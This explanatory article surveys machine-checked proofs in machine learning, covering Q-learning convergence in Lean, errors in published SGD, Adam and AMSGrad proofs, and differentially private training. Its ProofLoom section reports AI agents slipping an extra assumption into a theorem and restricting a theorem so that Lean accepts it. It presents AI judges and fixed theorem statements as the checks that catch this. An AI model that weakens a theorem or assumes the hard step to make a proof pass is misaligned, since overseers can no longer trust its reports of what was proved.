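Here Yₜ is the sample at step t, q is the table at the start of the block, and G(q, y) is the change that sample y would make to q at step size 1. Pᵏ(Yₜ, y) is the probability of going from Yₜ to y in k steps, and the sum is over all possible samples y. The idea is the same as in the machine example, where anyone can work out the probability 0.625 by following the machine step by step. Zhang needed about 1,000 lines of Lean to prove the equation, roughly a tenth of the project.

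One reason is that Mathlib defines a conditional expectation by its properties rather than by a formula. It must be a function that depends only on the history and has the same integral as the original quantity over every event in that history. Zhang had to prove that the right side of the equation has both properties, which included showing that the functions involved are measurable and have finite averages.

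The other difficulty is that the proof concerns infinite runs. Mathlib uses the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem to construct probabilities for whole runs from the probabilities of single steps. Its version lets each step depend on the entire history, so Zhang had to work through the construction and simplify it for a chain in which each step depends only on the current state. Sonoda and colleagues had avoided conditional expectations by finding another proof of their generalisation bound, but conditional expectations are hard to avoid in Q-learning because its samples are dependent.

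Zhang started without knowing Lean and finished in three months, working part-time with help from AI chatbots. Newer systems such as *ProofLoom* (2026) automate similar work in stochastic optimisation.

### Errors in published proofs

Mathematicians had already proved on paper that Q-learning converges, and the Lean proof did not overturn that result. Zhang's case for checking it by machine is that convergence proofs in reinforcement learning are delicate and that peer review has missed serious errors in them. Zhang gives three examples:

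- Degris, White and Sutton published a paper in 2012 on learning one policy while following another. According to their own erratum, one of its major results was entirely wrong.
- Wan, Naik and Sutton reported in 2021 that an earlier peer-reviewed paper had given only a "pseudoproof" of what became their own main result.
- Vivek Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation had a major gap in its first edition, which Borkar acknowledged and repaired in the second.

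Zhang adds that experts know of other, undocumented gaps. These examples show that errors get through, but not how common they are. Zhang does not credit a proof assistant with finding any of the three, but Chevallier did find a minor error through formalisation, in a proof by Martin Puterman about Markov decision processes.

Zhang also knew of no earlier work in the field that had checked every detail about measurability and finite averages. Leaving these details unchecked is probably harmless when there are finitely many states and actions. Zhang thinks some published theorems may need extra assumptions when there are infinitely many.

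### Methods without a formal proof

Zhang's project page, *RL Theory in Lean*, lists convergence theorems for only two algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal difference (TD) learning. Linear TD estimates the value of following a fixed policy with a weighted sum of features instead of a table. *TorchLean* also defines Markov decision processes in Lean, but its proofs do not cover its training code.

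**Changing policies.** In practice, a learner usually comes to choose actions with high values in its table more often. Each change to the table then alters which samples come next, so the long-run frequencies that define f keep changing. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have the same problem. Researchers have analysed several such methods on paper, but Zhang expects formalising them to require major changes to the Lean framework.

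Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, so changing the estimate for one state-action pair also changes others. When estimates are linked this way, even a model with one parameter can diverge. Suppose a problem has two states, A and B, and two actions, one leading to A and the other to B. There are no rewards, so every true value is zero. The model predicts w for going from A to B, 2w for staying in B, and 0 for the action leading to A from either state. Setting w to zero would make every prediction correct.

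Let γ be 0.9, let w start above zero, and let the behaviour policy choose B one time in ten. When the learner goes from A to B, the target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so the update raises w by 0.8αw. When it stays in B, the target is 0.2w below the prediction of 2w. This prediction changes twice as fast as w, so the update lowers w by 0.4αw, but this happens only a ninth as often. As a result, w grows without limit, even though the example meets every condition of Zhang's theorem except the use of a table. Deep Q-learning often works in practice, but a proof that it converges would need assumptions that rule out this behaviour.

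**Speed.** Zhang's theorem does not bound how long learning takes. Qian and colleagues proved on paper that for ν below 1 the squared error eventually shrinks faster than t^(−ζ) for any ζ below 3ν/2 − 1. In May 2026, *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Xie and Zhang, raised this limit to 2ν − 1 and extended the result to every ν above 1/2. With ν = 0.8, the limit on ζ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. At those limits, a run 100 times as long would reduce the squared error by a factor of about 16 instead of 2.5.

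Instead of using blocks, Liu and colleagues added a correction to the measure of error. It accounts in advance for the predictable part of the noise, such as the 8/9 of a visit that the good state loses when the machine is worn. Their proof is not in Lean, and their rates describe only eventual behavior, so a user cannot tell from them when to stop. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) derives bounds for Q-learning that hold after a finite number of steps, but its proofs are also on paper.

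A finite-time bound does exist in Lean for a much simpler problem, the linear bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions in a single state. *Accelerated Dopant Screening in Oxide Semiconductors via Multi-Fidelity Contextual Bandits* (2026) bounds the total reward the learner loses compared with always choosing the best action. After T steps, the loss is at most a constant times d√(T log T), where d is the number of features describing each action. The Lean development assumes 12 standard results about matrices as axioms because Mathlib did not yet contain them.

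## Stochastic gradient methods: proofs written by AI agents and the errors they found

SGD, like Q-learning, learns from noisy samples. A standard theorem bounds how many steps it needs to reach a point where the gradient is small. Most developers train networks with variants of SGD such as Adam, whose convergence proofs are more complicated and have repeatedly contained errors. In 2026, AI agents began writing large numbers of machine-checked versions of such proofs and found more errors while doing so.

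### How many steps SGD needs

The theorem uses the same smoothness constant L as the gradient descent theorems and assumes that the loss f starts at most Δ above its lowest value. At each step, the gradient estimate g must be unbiased given everything that has happened so far. Its variance, the average of |g − ∇f(x)|², must be at most σ².

An SGD step replaces x with x − ηg, where η is the step size. The smoothness inequality gives

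f(x − ηg) ≤ f(x) − η∇f(x)·g + (Lη²/2)|g|².

Now average over the random choice of batch. Because g is unbiased, the average of ∇f(x)·g is |∇f(x)|², and the average of |g|² is at most |∇f(x)|² + σ². If η is at most 1/L, the expected loss after the step is therefore at most

f(x) − (η/2)|∇f(x)|² + (Lη²/2)σ².

The middle term is the progress from following the gradient, and the last is the damage from noise. The loss cannot fall by more than Δ in total, so adding up T steps shows that the average of |∇f(x)|² over the run is at most

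2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ².

A smaller step size reduces the damage but slows the progress. To bring the total down to ε², we can set η = ε²/(2Lσ²), which makes the second term ε²/2. The first term is also ε²/2 after

T = 8LΔσ²/ε⁴

steps. With L = 10, Δ = 2, σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, LΔσ²/ε⁴ is 2 billion, and the constant 8 raises this to 16 billion. The step size is 0.000005. Gradient descent on all the data needed at most 400,000 steps for the same L, Δ and ε. Larger batches help less than they seem to. Averaging over 1,000 independent examples cuts σ² by a factor of 1,000 and the number of steps to 16 million, but the run still processes 16 billion examples.

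The program cannot identify which steps had a small gradient, because computing the true gradient requires all the data. The theorem therefore applies to the parameters at a randomly chosen step. By Markov's inequality, the gradient there is longer than 10ε with probability at most 1%.

Ghadimi and Lan proved a bound of this kind, and Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that no method using such estimates can improve on it by more than a constant factor. On the losses in their proof, a method has to find about LΔ/ε² useful directions one after another. Because of the noise, each estimate reveals the next direction with a probability of only about ε²/σ², so finding it takes about σ²/ε² attempts. If the estimates from any one batch also change smoothly with the parameters, methods such as SPIDER, which compare gradients at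 two points on the same batch, need a number of steps that grows as 1/ε³ instead of 1/ε⁴.

The condition that g is unbiased "given everything that has happened so far" is easy to overlook. Suppose the loss is x²/2, so the true gradient is x, and the estimate is x + Z, where a fair coin toss sets Z to 1 or −1. At any fixed x, this estimate is unbiased and has variance 1. But if the program tosses the coin once and reuses the result at every step, SGD converges to −Z, where the true gradient has length 1.

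### What a small gradient leaves open

A point is approximately stationary if the gradient there has length at most ε. As with gradient descent, such a point could be a poor local minimum, a saddle point or even a maximum. Arjevani and colleagues use this weak criterion because finding a point with nearly minimal loss, or even testing whether a point is a local minimum, is intractable for smooth losses in general.

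The noise in SGD often pushes it away from a maximum, but *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) shows that it can also drive SGD towards one. For example, suppose half the training examples have the loss 0.45w² and the other half −0.55w². The average loss is −0.05w², which is highest at w = 0. With a step size of 1, each step multiplies w by either 0.1 or 2.1. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.21, so w shrinks to zero. With a step size of 0.01, the factors are 0.991 and 1.011, whose product is slightly above 1, so w moves away from the maximum.

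*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that SGD and Adam fail, with high probability, to converge to the lowest possible loss when training deep ReLU networks. The trained networks may still be useful, since a network can work well without reaching the lowest loss. The theorem about small gradients might not apply to large networks, because it assumes smoothness, which they may lack.

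### Adam and its incorrect proof

Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, list GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 among the language models that developers trained with Adam or its close variant AdamW. For each parameter x with gradient estimate g, Adam keeps two running averages and then updates x:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

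v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

x ← x − αm/√v.

Dividing by √v makes steps smaller for parameters whose recent gradients are large. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Most programs add a tiny constant to √v to avoid dividing by zero.

Kingma and Ba claimed to prove that Adam's average regret per step goes to zero for convex losses that change at every step. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed x. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, a revision of their 2018 paper, showed that the claim is false. The original proof assumed that α/√v never increases. This is true if v stays constant and α shrinks, but Adam's v falls whenever recent gradients are small.

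Their counterexample has one parameter, x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The losses repeat every three steps, for example 3x, −x and −x. These add up to x, so the best choice is x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, the averages settle into the pattern below, where each move is a multiple of α.

| Gradient | √v | Adam's move | AMSGrad's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
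| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Total | | +0.68 | −0.35 |

The one large gradient moves x in the right direction, but it also raises v, which makes that step smaller. By the time the small gradients arrive, v has fallen again. Adam therefore drifts to x = 1, the worst choice, and its average regret approaches 2/3.

A β₂ of 0.1 is unusually low, and with β₂ = 0.999 Adam would move in the right direction on these losses. But Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, Adam fails on some sequence of losses. In one experiment with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the gradient was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end.

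Their repair, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example this divisor is always 2.86, so AMSGrad moves towards −1. They proved that its average regret goes to zero, but that proof had errors too. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Phuong and Phong (2019) pointed out that the proof treated the values of β₁ at different steps as equal, although the theorem allowed them to differ. They supplied a new proof. In their 2019 revision, Reddi and colleagues also acknowledge that the original regret bound was missing a constant factor.

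### What researchers have since proved about Adam

Heilman and Mohanty extended the counterexample to every fixed β₁ and β₂, and their result also covers AdamW and Muon, a newer optimiser. They use gradients of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, with δ chosen after β₁ and β₂, and the average regret is 2δ/3. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam moves in the wrong direction only if δ is below about 0.00005, so the average regret is less than 0.00004. It never goes to zero, contrary to the original theorem, but few users would notice the difference.

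In practice, developers know their problem before they choose Adam's settings. In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a fixed class of problems, Adam converges if β₂ is close enough to 1 and β₁ is below √β₂. If some gradient noise remains at the stationary points, Adam only reaches a neighbourhood of those points, which shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. They also proved that Adam can diverge to infinity if β₂ is too small.

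How close β₂ must be to 1 depends on n, the number of batches in the dataset. Their theorem requires 1 − β₂ to be at most a constant times (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n⁵. For 1,000 batches, 1/n⁵ is 10⁻¹⁵, so the usual β₂ of 0.999 would qualify only if the constant were at least 10¹². Zhang, Li and colleagues do not claim that the fifth power is necessary. Their experiments, and several by other groups on language models, support the general advice to raise β₂ when batches are small.

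Other results show how sensitive Adam is to the data. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) proves that on strongly convex quadratic losses with random data, which are among the easiest stochastic problems, Adam converges to the true minimum if and only if the data distribution is symmetric. For example, suppose the data are 0, 0 and 3, and the loss is the squared distance from w to one of these numbers, chosen at random. The best w is the mean, 1. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, m/√v is always 1 or −1, so w moves a fixed distance towards the chosen number. Two-thirds of the moves are towards 0, so w ends up there instead. The error shrinks in proportion to 1 − β₂, so it is much smaller at normal settings.

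The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU networks, whose losses have kinks. *Adam Converges in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives the first bound on how fast Adam converges on such losses, but only for a version that multiplies the step size by a random number at every step. Normal training doesn't do this, and it is an open question whether a similar bound holds without the random factor.

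### How ProofLoom writes a proof

Reviewers had accepted the flawed proofs for both Adam and AMSGrad, so machine checking is attractive, but until recently it took too much work. *OptProver* (2026) notes that the Lean library Optlib contains convergence proofs for gradient descent and two related methods. However, most of the results needed to connect Lean's probability theory to stochastic methods were missing.

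*ProofLoom*, by Feiming Wang, Daibo Li and Kun Yuan, describes a system of AI agents that fills these gaps automatically. Its input is a published algorithm, a theorem about it and the published proof. The work then proceeds as follows:

1. A modelling agent writes a Lean model, which defines the algorithm's updates, its randomness, the assumptions and the theorem.
2. A planner breaks the published proof into smaller claims, and a prover writes Lean proofs of them.
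3. An auditor traces which lemmas the Lean proof uses and compares them with the published argument.
4. If the model cannot express a step of the proof, another agent proposes a change to it. The agent has to list every definition it changed, the passage that supports each change, and any new claims that need proof.
5. A judge, also an AI agent, reads those passages and accepts or rejects the change.

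The fourth step is often necessary. Many published proofs use the fact that the noise averages to zero at the current parameters. Proving this in Lean requires a model that specifies how the parameters depend on past samples and how the next sample is drawn, which is the detail that was wrong in the coin example. The agents may not discover that the model lacks this information until they reach a step in the proof that needs it.

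The judge's main task is to separate the paper's assumptions from its conclusions. The model may assume a fact that the paper assumes, but the agents have to prove any fact that the paper derives. Without this rule, an agent could finish any difficult proof by assuming the difficult step.

Wang, Li and Yuan tested ProofLoom on ten algorithms from a textbook by Guanghui Lan and five from research papers. A human expert and a language model separately rated each result from 1 to 7, and a second expert settled disagreements. A result that assumed a central step of the proof could score at most 5. Every system used GPT-5.5 and had 48 hours per task. ProofLoom averaged 6.3 on the textbook and 6.4 on the papers, while Archon, the best of six other systems, averaged 4.9 and 5.0. The developers had tuned ProofLoom on some of the textbook tasks, so the scores on the research papers are the fairer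 comparison.

The full collection has 33 developments with 490,693 lines of Lean, an average of about 15,000 each. None uses "sorry", the keyword that makes Lean accept a missing proof. The collection includes AMSGrad but not Adam. One development, of 76,065 lines, is unreleased because the paper it accompanies has not yet appeared.

### Twenty-eight discrepancies

The agents' work exposed 28 errors affecting 22 of the 33 developments: incorrect formulas, gaps in proofs and mismatches between an algorithm and its analysis. Later versions of the original papers had already corrected three of them. Most of the errors concern one step or formula and can be repaired, so they do not show that the final theorems are false.

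One theorem in Lan's textbook assumes that gradient estimates are unbiased at each fixed point but allows the samples to depend on each other. ProofLoom's counterexample reuses a single coin toss, much like the example above. In the paper on PAGE, another stochastic method, the theorem allows any step size up to a maximum, but its formula for the number of steps is correct only at the maximum. For the loss x²/2, starting from x = 1 with a step size of 0.001, the formula gives an average gradient of at most 0.1 after 100 steps, but the gradient, which equals x, is still above 0.9 by then.

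The most instructive case is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. Its developers proved a bound on the loss on new data. They assumed that adding random noise to the trained parameters does not lower this loss on average, where the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation ρ. Their proof then applies the assumption to noise with a smaller standard deviation,

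σ = ρ / (√k (1 + √(ln(n)/k))),

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. They needed the smaller value to keep most of the noise within a distance ρ. But an assumption about one amount of noise need not hold for another.

To see why, take a model with one parameter, x = 0, and the loss

ℓ(x) = 0.5 − 0.2 cos x + 0.1 cos 2x.

With no noise, the loss is 0.4. For normal noise with standard deviation s, the average of cos x is exp(−s²/2) and the average of cos 2x is exp(−2s²). If s = ρ = 2, these averages are 0.135 and 0.0003, and the average loss is 0.473, which is above 0.4, so the assumption holds. With n = 16, the formula gives σ = 0.75. If s = σ = 0.75, the averages are 0.755 and 0.324, and the average loss is 0.382, which is below 0.4, so the step in the proof fails.

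The reason is that the loss has a small peak at 0, dips to 0.35 on both sides, and much higher peaks of 0.8 further out. A little noise moves x into the dips, but a lot of noise also moves it onto the high peaks.

This counterexample refutes the step but not SAM's final bound, and it is not evidence against SAM as a training method. The repaired theorem directly assumes that noise with standard deviation σ does not lower the loss. The error was found because an agent had added this assumption to the Lean theorem to make the proof work, and the judge flagged it because it was not in the paper.

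### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean would have accepted the SAM theorem with the extra assumption, because the conclusion follows from it. *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) therefore separates formal validity from agreement in meaning with the original theorem, since the proof assistant can check only the first.

To measure how much the judge helps, Wang, Li and Yuan selected 43 points where a proof had got stuck. On each one, they ran the full system, a version without the judge, and a version without the planner and auditor. Experts then assessed each version's diagnosis and proposed repair.

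| System | Correct and faithful | Unresolved | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 33 | 9 | 1 |
| Without the judge | 29 | 8 | 6 |
| Without the planner and auditor | 29 | 13 | 1 |

Removing the judge raised the number of incorrect repairs from one to six. Removing the planner and auditor mostly left more problems unsolved. The numbers are small, but the pattern fits the agents' roles.

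One algorithm stores a gradient for each part of the loss and refreshes one per step. Its proof requires every stored gradient to be correct, including those not yet refreshed. The full system explicitly assumed that the initial gradients are correct, then proved by induction that the stored gradients stay correct. Without the judge, the system instead restricted which problems the theorem covered. Lean would accept that version too, but it is weaker than the published theorem.

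The judge is a language model and can be wrong. *ProofLoom* acknowledges that repeated errors could make a theorem differ from its source. In the project on statistical learning theory described earlier, three false statements passed several rounds of AI checks before people found counterexamples.

Other teams combine AI-written proofs with different safeguards. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to translate its results into Lean. After Lean's kernel accepted the proofs, a separate audit checked whether the theorems matched the paper and whether the proofs relied on unintended axioms. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes AutoOPT, which produced 7,384 lines of Lean about a new accelerated gradient method. A separate file fixes the statements of the ten main theorems and the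 permitted axioms, and a program confirms that the finished proofs match it. This prevents an agent from changing a theorem unnoticed, but someone still has to read the ten statements and decide whether they are the right ones.

### From Lean models to training code

ProofLoom's theorems are about mathematical models of algorithms, and the paper reports no link between these models and code that trains a network. A published proof can also fail to match its published algorithm, as ProofLoom's agents found with MARS, an optimiser for training large models. MARS limits the length of its corrected gradient to 1 before averaging it into the momentum, but part of the proof leaves out this limit. With a corrected gradient of 2, a previous momentum of 0 and β₁ = 0.5, the new momentum is 0.5 in the algorithm but 1 in that part of the proof.

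Bryant and colleagues' work in Isabelle comes closest to a verified optimiser that runs. Isabelle can generate executable code from the same definitions of gradient descent and the perceptron that their theorems cover. The code computes with exact fractions, which makes it slow, and it accepts only fractions as inputs. It also uses no random batches, so it is not SGD. Koonce's Lean programs train networks with millions of parameters, but the proofs cover individual update steps, not the result of many steps.

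Joining the two kinds of proof would also require dealing with rounding. In the SGD example above, the step size was 0.000005. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a parameter stored as 1 would stay at 1 for all 16 billion steps unless a gradient estimate was hundreds of times larger than normal.

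## Differentially private training: a guarantee that holds for any network

The theorems about SGD and Adam need assumptions about the loss that large networks may violate. One theorem about a modified form of SGD needs no such assumptions, and it bounds how much the trained model can reveal about any single training example.

The definition behind it, differential privacy, comes from work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2006. Call two datasets neighbours if one contains a single record that the other lacks and they are otherwise the same. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

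Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality has to hold whether the record is added or removed. Suppose δ is zero and ε is 2, so e^ε is 7.39. If a model trained without a patient's record has a 1% chance of revealing some fact about the patient, adding the record can raise that chance to at most 7.39%. The definition also limits attackers who try to infer whose records were in the training data. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people who were not in the data can correctly flag at most 7.39% of those who were.

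The number δ allows for rare failures and has to be very small. A program that published each record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, it would publish one person's record on average. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ below 1/N, where N is the number of records.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the standard method, which people usually call DP-SGD. Each step works as follows:

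1. Put each of the N examples into the batch independently with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size, qN, and take an ordinary gradient step.

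Because of the clipping, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C. The toy example from the first section has a gradient of −16 at w = 1, but with C = 4 it contributes only −4. With σ = 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 16, which easily hides that contribution.

The remaining task is to add up the privacy cost of all the steps. In the worst case, the extra example's gradient has length C. Measured in units of C along that gradient, the noisy sum without the example has a normal density μ₀ with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With the example, the mean is 1 whenever the example is in the batch, so the density is

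μ = (1 − q)μ₀ + qμ₁,

where μ₁ has mean 1. The privacy loss of an outcome z is ln(μ(z)/μ₀(z)), the strength of the evidence that z gives about the example. Losses from successive steps add up, but adding the worst losses would greatly overstate the total, because large losses are rare and seldom occur together.

Abadi and colleagues instead bounded α(λ), the logarithm of the average of exp(λ × loss). These bounds also add up, even though each step's gradients depend on the earlier steps. Markov's inequality, which also appeared in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, then shows that T steps are (ε, δ)-private with

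δ = exp(Tα(λ) − λε)

for any allowed λ. When q is small, the main term of α(λ) is

q²λ(λ + 1)(exp(1/σ²) − 1) / (2(1 − q)).

It contains q² rather than q because the first-order term is an integral of μ₁ − μ₀, which is zero since both densities integrate to 1. A step that samples 1% of the data therefore adds about a ten-thousandth as much privacy loss as a step that uses all of it.

Take q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the data. The total is then 0.0326λ(λ + 1), and solving for ε gives

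ε = 0.0326(λ + 1) + 11.51/λ.

The smallest value is about 1.26, at λ = 19, which matches the result Abadi and colleagues calculated numerically. The best general theorem before their work gave 9.34. A value of 1.26 limits the change in any probability to a factor of 3.5, while 9.34 allows a factor of about 11,000.

### Why the network does not matter

The proof concerns the noise and does not use the loss, so it holds even if the loss is not convex or smooth, or if training diverges. It would also hold if a backward rule were wrong in the way Certigrad rules out, as long as each gradient depends only on its own example and the current parameters, and the program still clips it. The formula for ε does not include the number of parameters.

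The theorem also holds against an attacker who sees the parameters after every step and may have chosen all the other training examples. Nothing the attacker later computes from the model can weaken the guarantee. Of the properties proved for stochastic training, this one applies most directly to large networks.

However, the theorem does not imply that the model is useful. A program that returns random parameters without using its data is private with ε = 0. Clipping can even reverse the direction of a training step. Suppose four examples have gradients of −16, 5, 5 and 5, which average −0.25. Clipping with C = 4 changes them to −4, 4, 4 and 4, which average 2. The clipped average is a biased estimate of the gradient, so the bound on SGD from the previous section does not apply.

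### From handwritten digits to VaultGemma

Abadi and colleagues trained a network with about 70,000 parameters on the MNIST digits. It reached 98.3% accuracy without differential privacy, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2, and 90% with ε = 0.5.

Nine years later, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest openly released language model yet trained with differential privacy from the start. The model's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences.

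The batches were that large because of the noise. With σ = 0.614 and a billion coordinates, the noise vector added at each step is about 19,400C long. The sum of 518,000 clipped gradients can be much longer, up to 518,000C. With the same σ and a batch of 500, the noise would be at least 39 times as long as the sum.

The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy: a recent Google model of the same size and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

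| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's researchers estimated that private training leaves models roughly five years behind. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text written by the same models. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2%, Gemma 3 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%. On science topics, VaultGemma scored only slightly higher than GPT-2 (39.5% against 39.1%).

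VaultGemma's guarantee protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. A person whose address appears in many sequences gets much weaker protection. The training mixture could contain the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. If δ is ignored, removing k sequences can change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to e^(kε). For seven copies and ε = 2, that factor is about 1.2 million.

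The value of δ is also less strict than it looks. The dataset of 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ is slightly above 1/N, where N is the number of sequences. VaultGemma is still not likely to publish a sequence, because Gaussian noise does not fail in an all-or-nothing way. The same training run satisfies the definition with a smaller δ and a somewhat larger ε.

The protection seems to work in practice. The researchers gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorised passages, even when they allowed small differences, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

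Privately fine-tuning a pretrained model takes much less compute than private pretraining. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues at Google, 2026) presents tools for it. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so if the original model has memorised someone's address, private fine-tuning does not remove it.

### How programs have broken the theorem

The theorem assumes noise with a continuous distribution, but a computer can produce only certain numbers. Suppose a program adds noise to a count, and its generator returns only multiples of 0.4. The output can be 6.2 if the true count is 5 but not if it is 6, so an attacker who sees 6.2 can rule out 6. Real floating-point noise has much finer gaps but the same weakness, and Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that attackers could exploit it.

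Another common mismatch is that the proof assumes independent sampling, but programs usually shuffle the data and cut it into batches for efficiency, as Abadi and colleagues noted. With q = 0.01, independent sampling leaves a given example out of all of 100 consecutive batches 37% of the time, whereas shuffling includes it in every full pass. When the data is shuffled, the formula for ε describes a different program from the one that ran. VaultGemma's developers sampled independently, padded or cut the batches to a fixed size, and used an accounting method designed for this procedure.

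Step 4 can also leak information if the size of the dataset is secret, because dividing by qN leaves noise with a standard deviation of σC/(qN), which depends on that size. Suppose every batch contains the whole dataset, and an attacker wants to know whether it has 100 records or 101. The two noise levels differ by 1%. In a model with a million parameters, each step gives the attacker a million samples of the noise, enough to measure its standard deviation to within about 0.07%.

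Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, analysed this problem and found that the guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows. They also tested four published training methods on small datasets and measured more leakage than the standard analysis allows. Three of the methods use Meta's Opacus library. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, found the same flaw in Opacus but consider it a violation mainly for small datasets, since one record matters less in a large one. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss can still be significant with large datasets. VaultGemma's guarantee avoids the issue by comparing datasets of equal size, one of which has a blank in place of a sequence.

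Cebere and colleagues examined 12 privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers, replacing the noisy outputs of the second run with those from the first. If any other supposedly public value differs between the runs, it must depend on the private data. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise generator differ by more than the bound assumed in the program.

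Most of the bugs were simple. One library removed extreme values from the data but then computed its statistic from the original data. Another used a formula that gave zero noise for certain settings. The tool found no violation in the DP-SGD code of JAX-Privacy, the library behind VaultGemma, but it could check only the datasets and execution paths that the researchers tried.

Other audits treat the whole program as a black box and attack its output. If an attack flags 30% of the people in the training data and 1% of the others, then ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4, when δ is negligible. That would refute a claim that ε is 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) describes this method and notes that audits have found bugs in several DP-SGD implementations.

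A failed attack proves much less, since a better one might succeed. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) shows that black-box audits cannot establish any privacy guarantee. A dishonest developer can build in a backdoor that outputs the training data when triggered, and such an audit cannot detect it.

### What has been verified

The noise generator has the strongest proofs. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) describes SampCert, a Lean library with more than 12,000 lines of proof. Its generators return whole numbers and use only exact arithmetic, which avoids the floating-point problem.

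One of them draws from the discrete Laplace distribution, in which the probability of z is proportional to exp(−|z|/t). It repeats a trial that succeeds with probability exp(−1/t), counts the successes before the first failure, and tosses a coin for the sign. If the result is "minus zero", it starts again. Without this restart, the probability of zero would double relative to every other result. For a count that one person can change by 1, with t = 1, this would raise ε from 1 to 1.69. An ordinary test might not reveal the error, but the Lean proof would fail.

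The loop has no fixed limit on its length, which makes it harder to analyse, so the proof first considers a version that stops after k rounds. In this version, the probability of needing exactly n trials is correct once k reaches n + 1 and stays the same for larger k. The unlimited loop therefore has the correct distribution.

de Medeiros and colleagues also verified a generator for discrete Gaussian noise and proved the privacy of adding that noise to a whole-number statistic. Their generator ran more than twice as fast as an earlier program by the researchers who designed the algorithm. They had proved that two methods of drawing Laplace noise give identical distributions, so the program can safely switch to whichever is faster.

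Amazon Web Services uses these generators in its privacy products. It has not deployed SampCert's verified queries, which would be harder to fit into its existing database code. The trusted base includes the operating system's source of random bytes and either 57 lines of C++ or, in the version Amazon uses, the translation from Lean to Python through another language, Dafny.

More recently, Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)*, proved that the training loop itself is private for a form of DP-SGD. The proof allows any measurable function as the gradient, so it applies to any network. The development has 18,043 lines, most of them about general facts such as how privacy losses combine.

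The bound is very loose. With the settings that gave ε = 1.26 above, it gives an ε of about 37, which is too large to be useful. Part of the difference arises because Sato's definition of neighbouring datasets replaces a record rather than removing one, and a replacement can change the sum by 2C.

Sato also reports a gap in the lemma behind the tighter bound, but it concerns an algorithm that adds noise to each example's gradient, whereas the 2016 version adds noise once to the sum. Suppose the dataset has one record. If Sato's version does not sample it, the output is exactly zero, so a nonzero output proves that the record exists. The 2016 version adds noise even to an empty batch, so this counterexample does not affect it.

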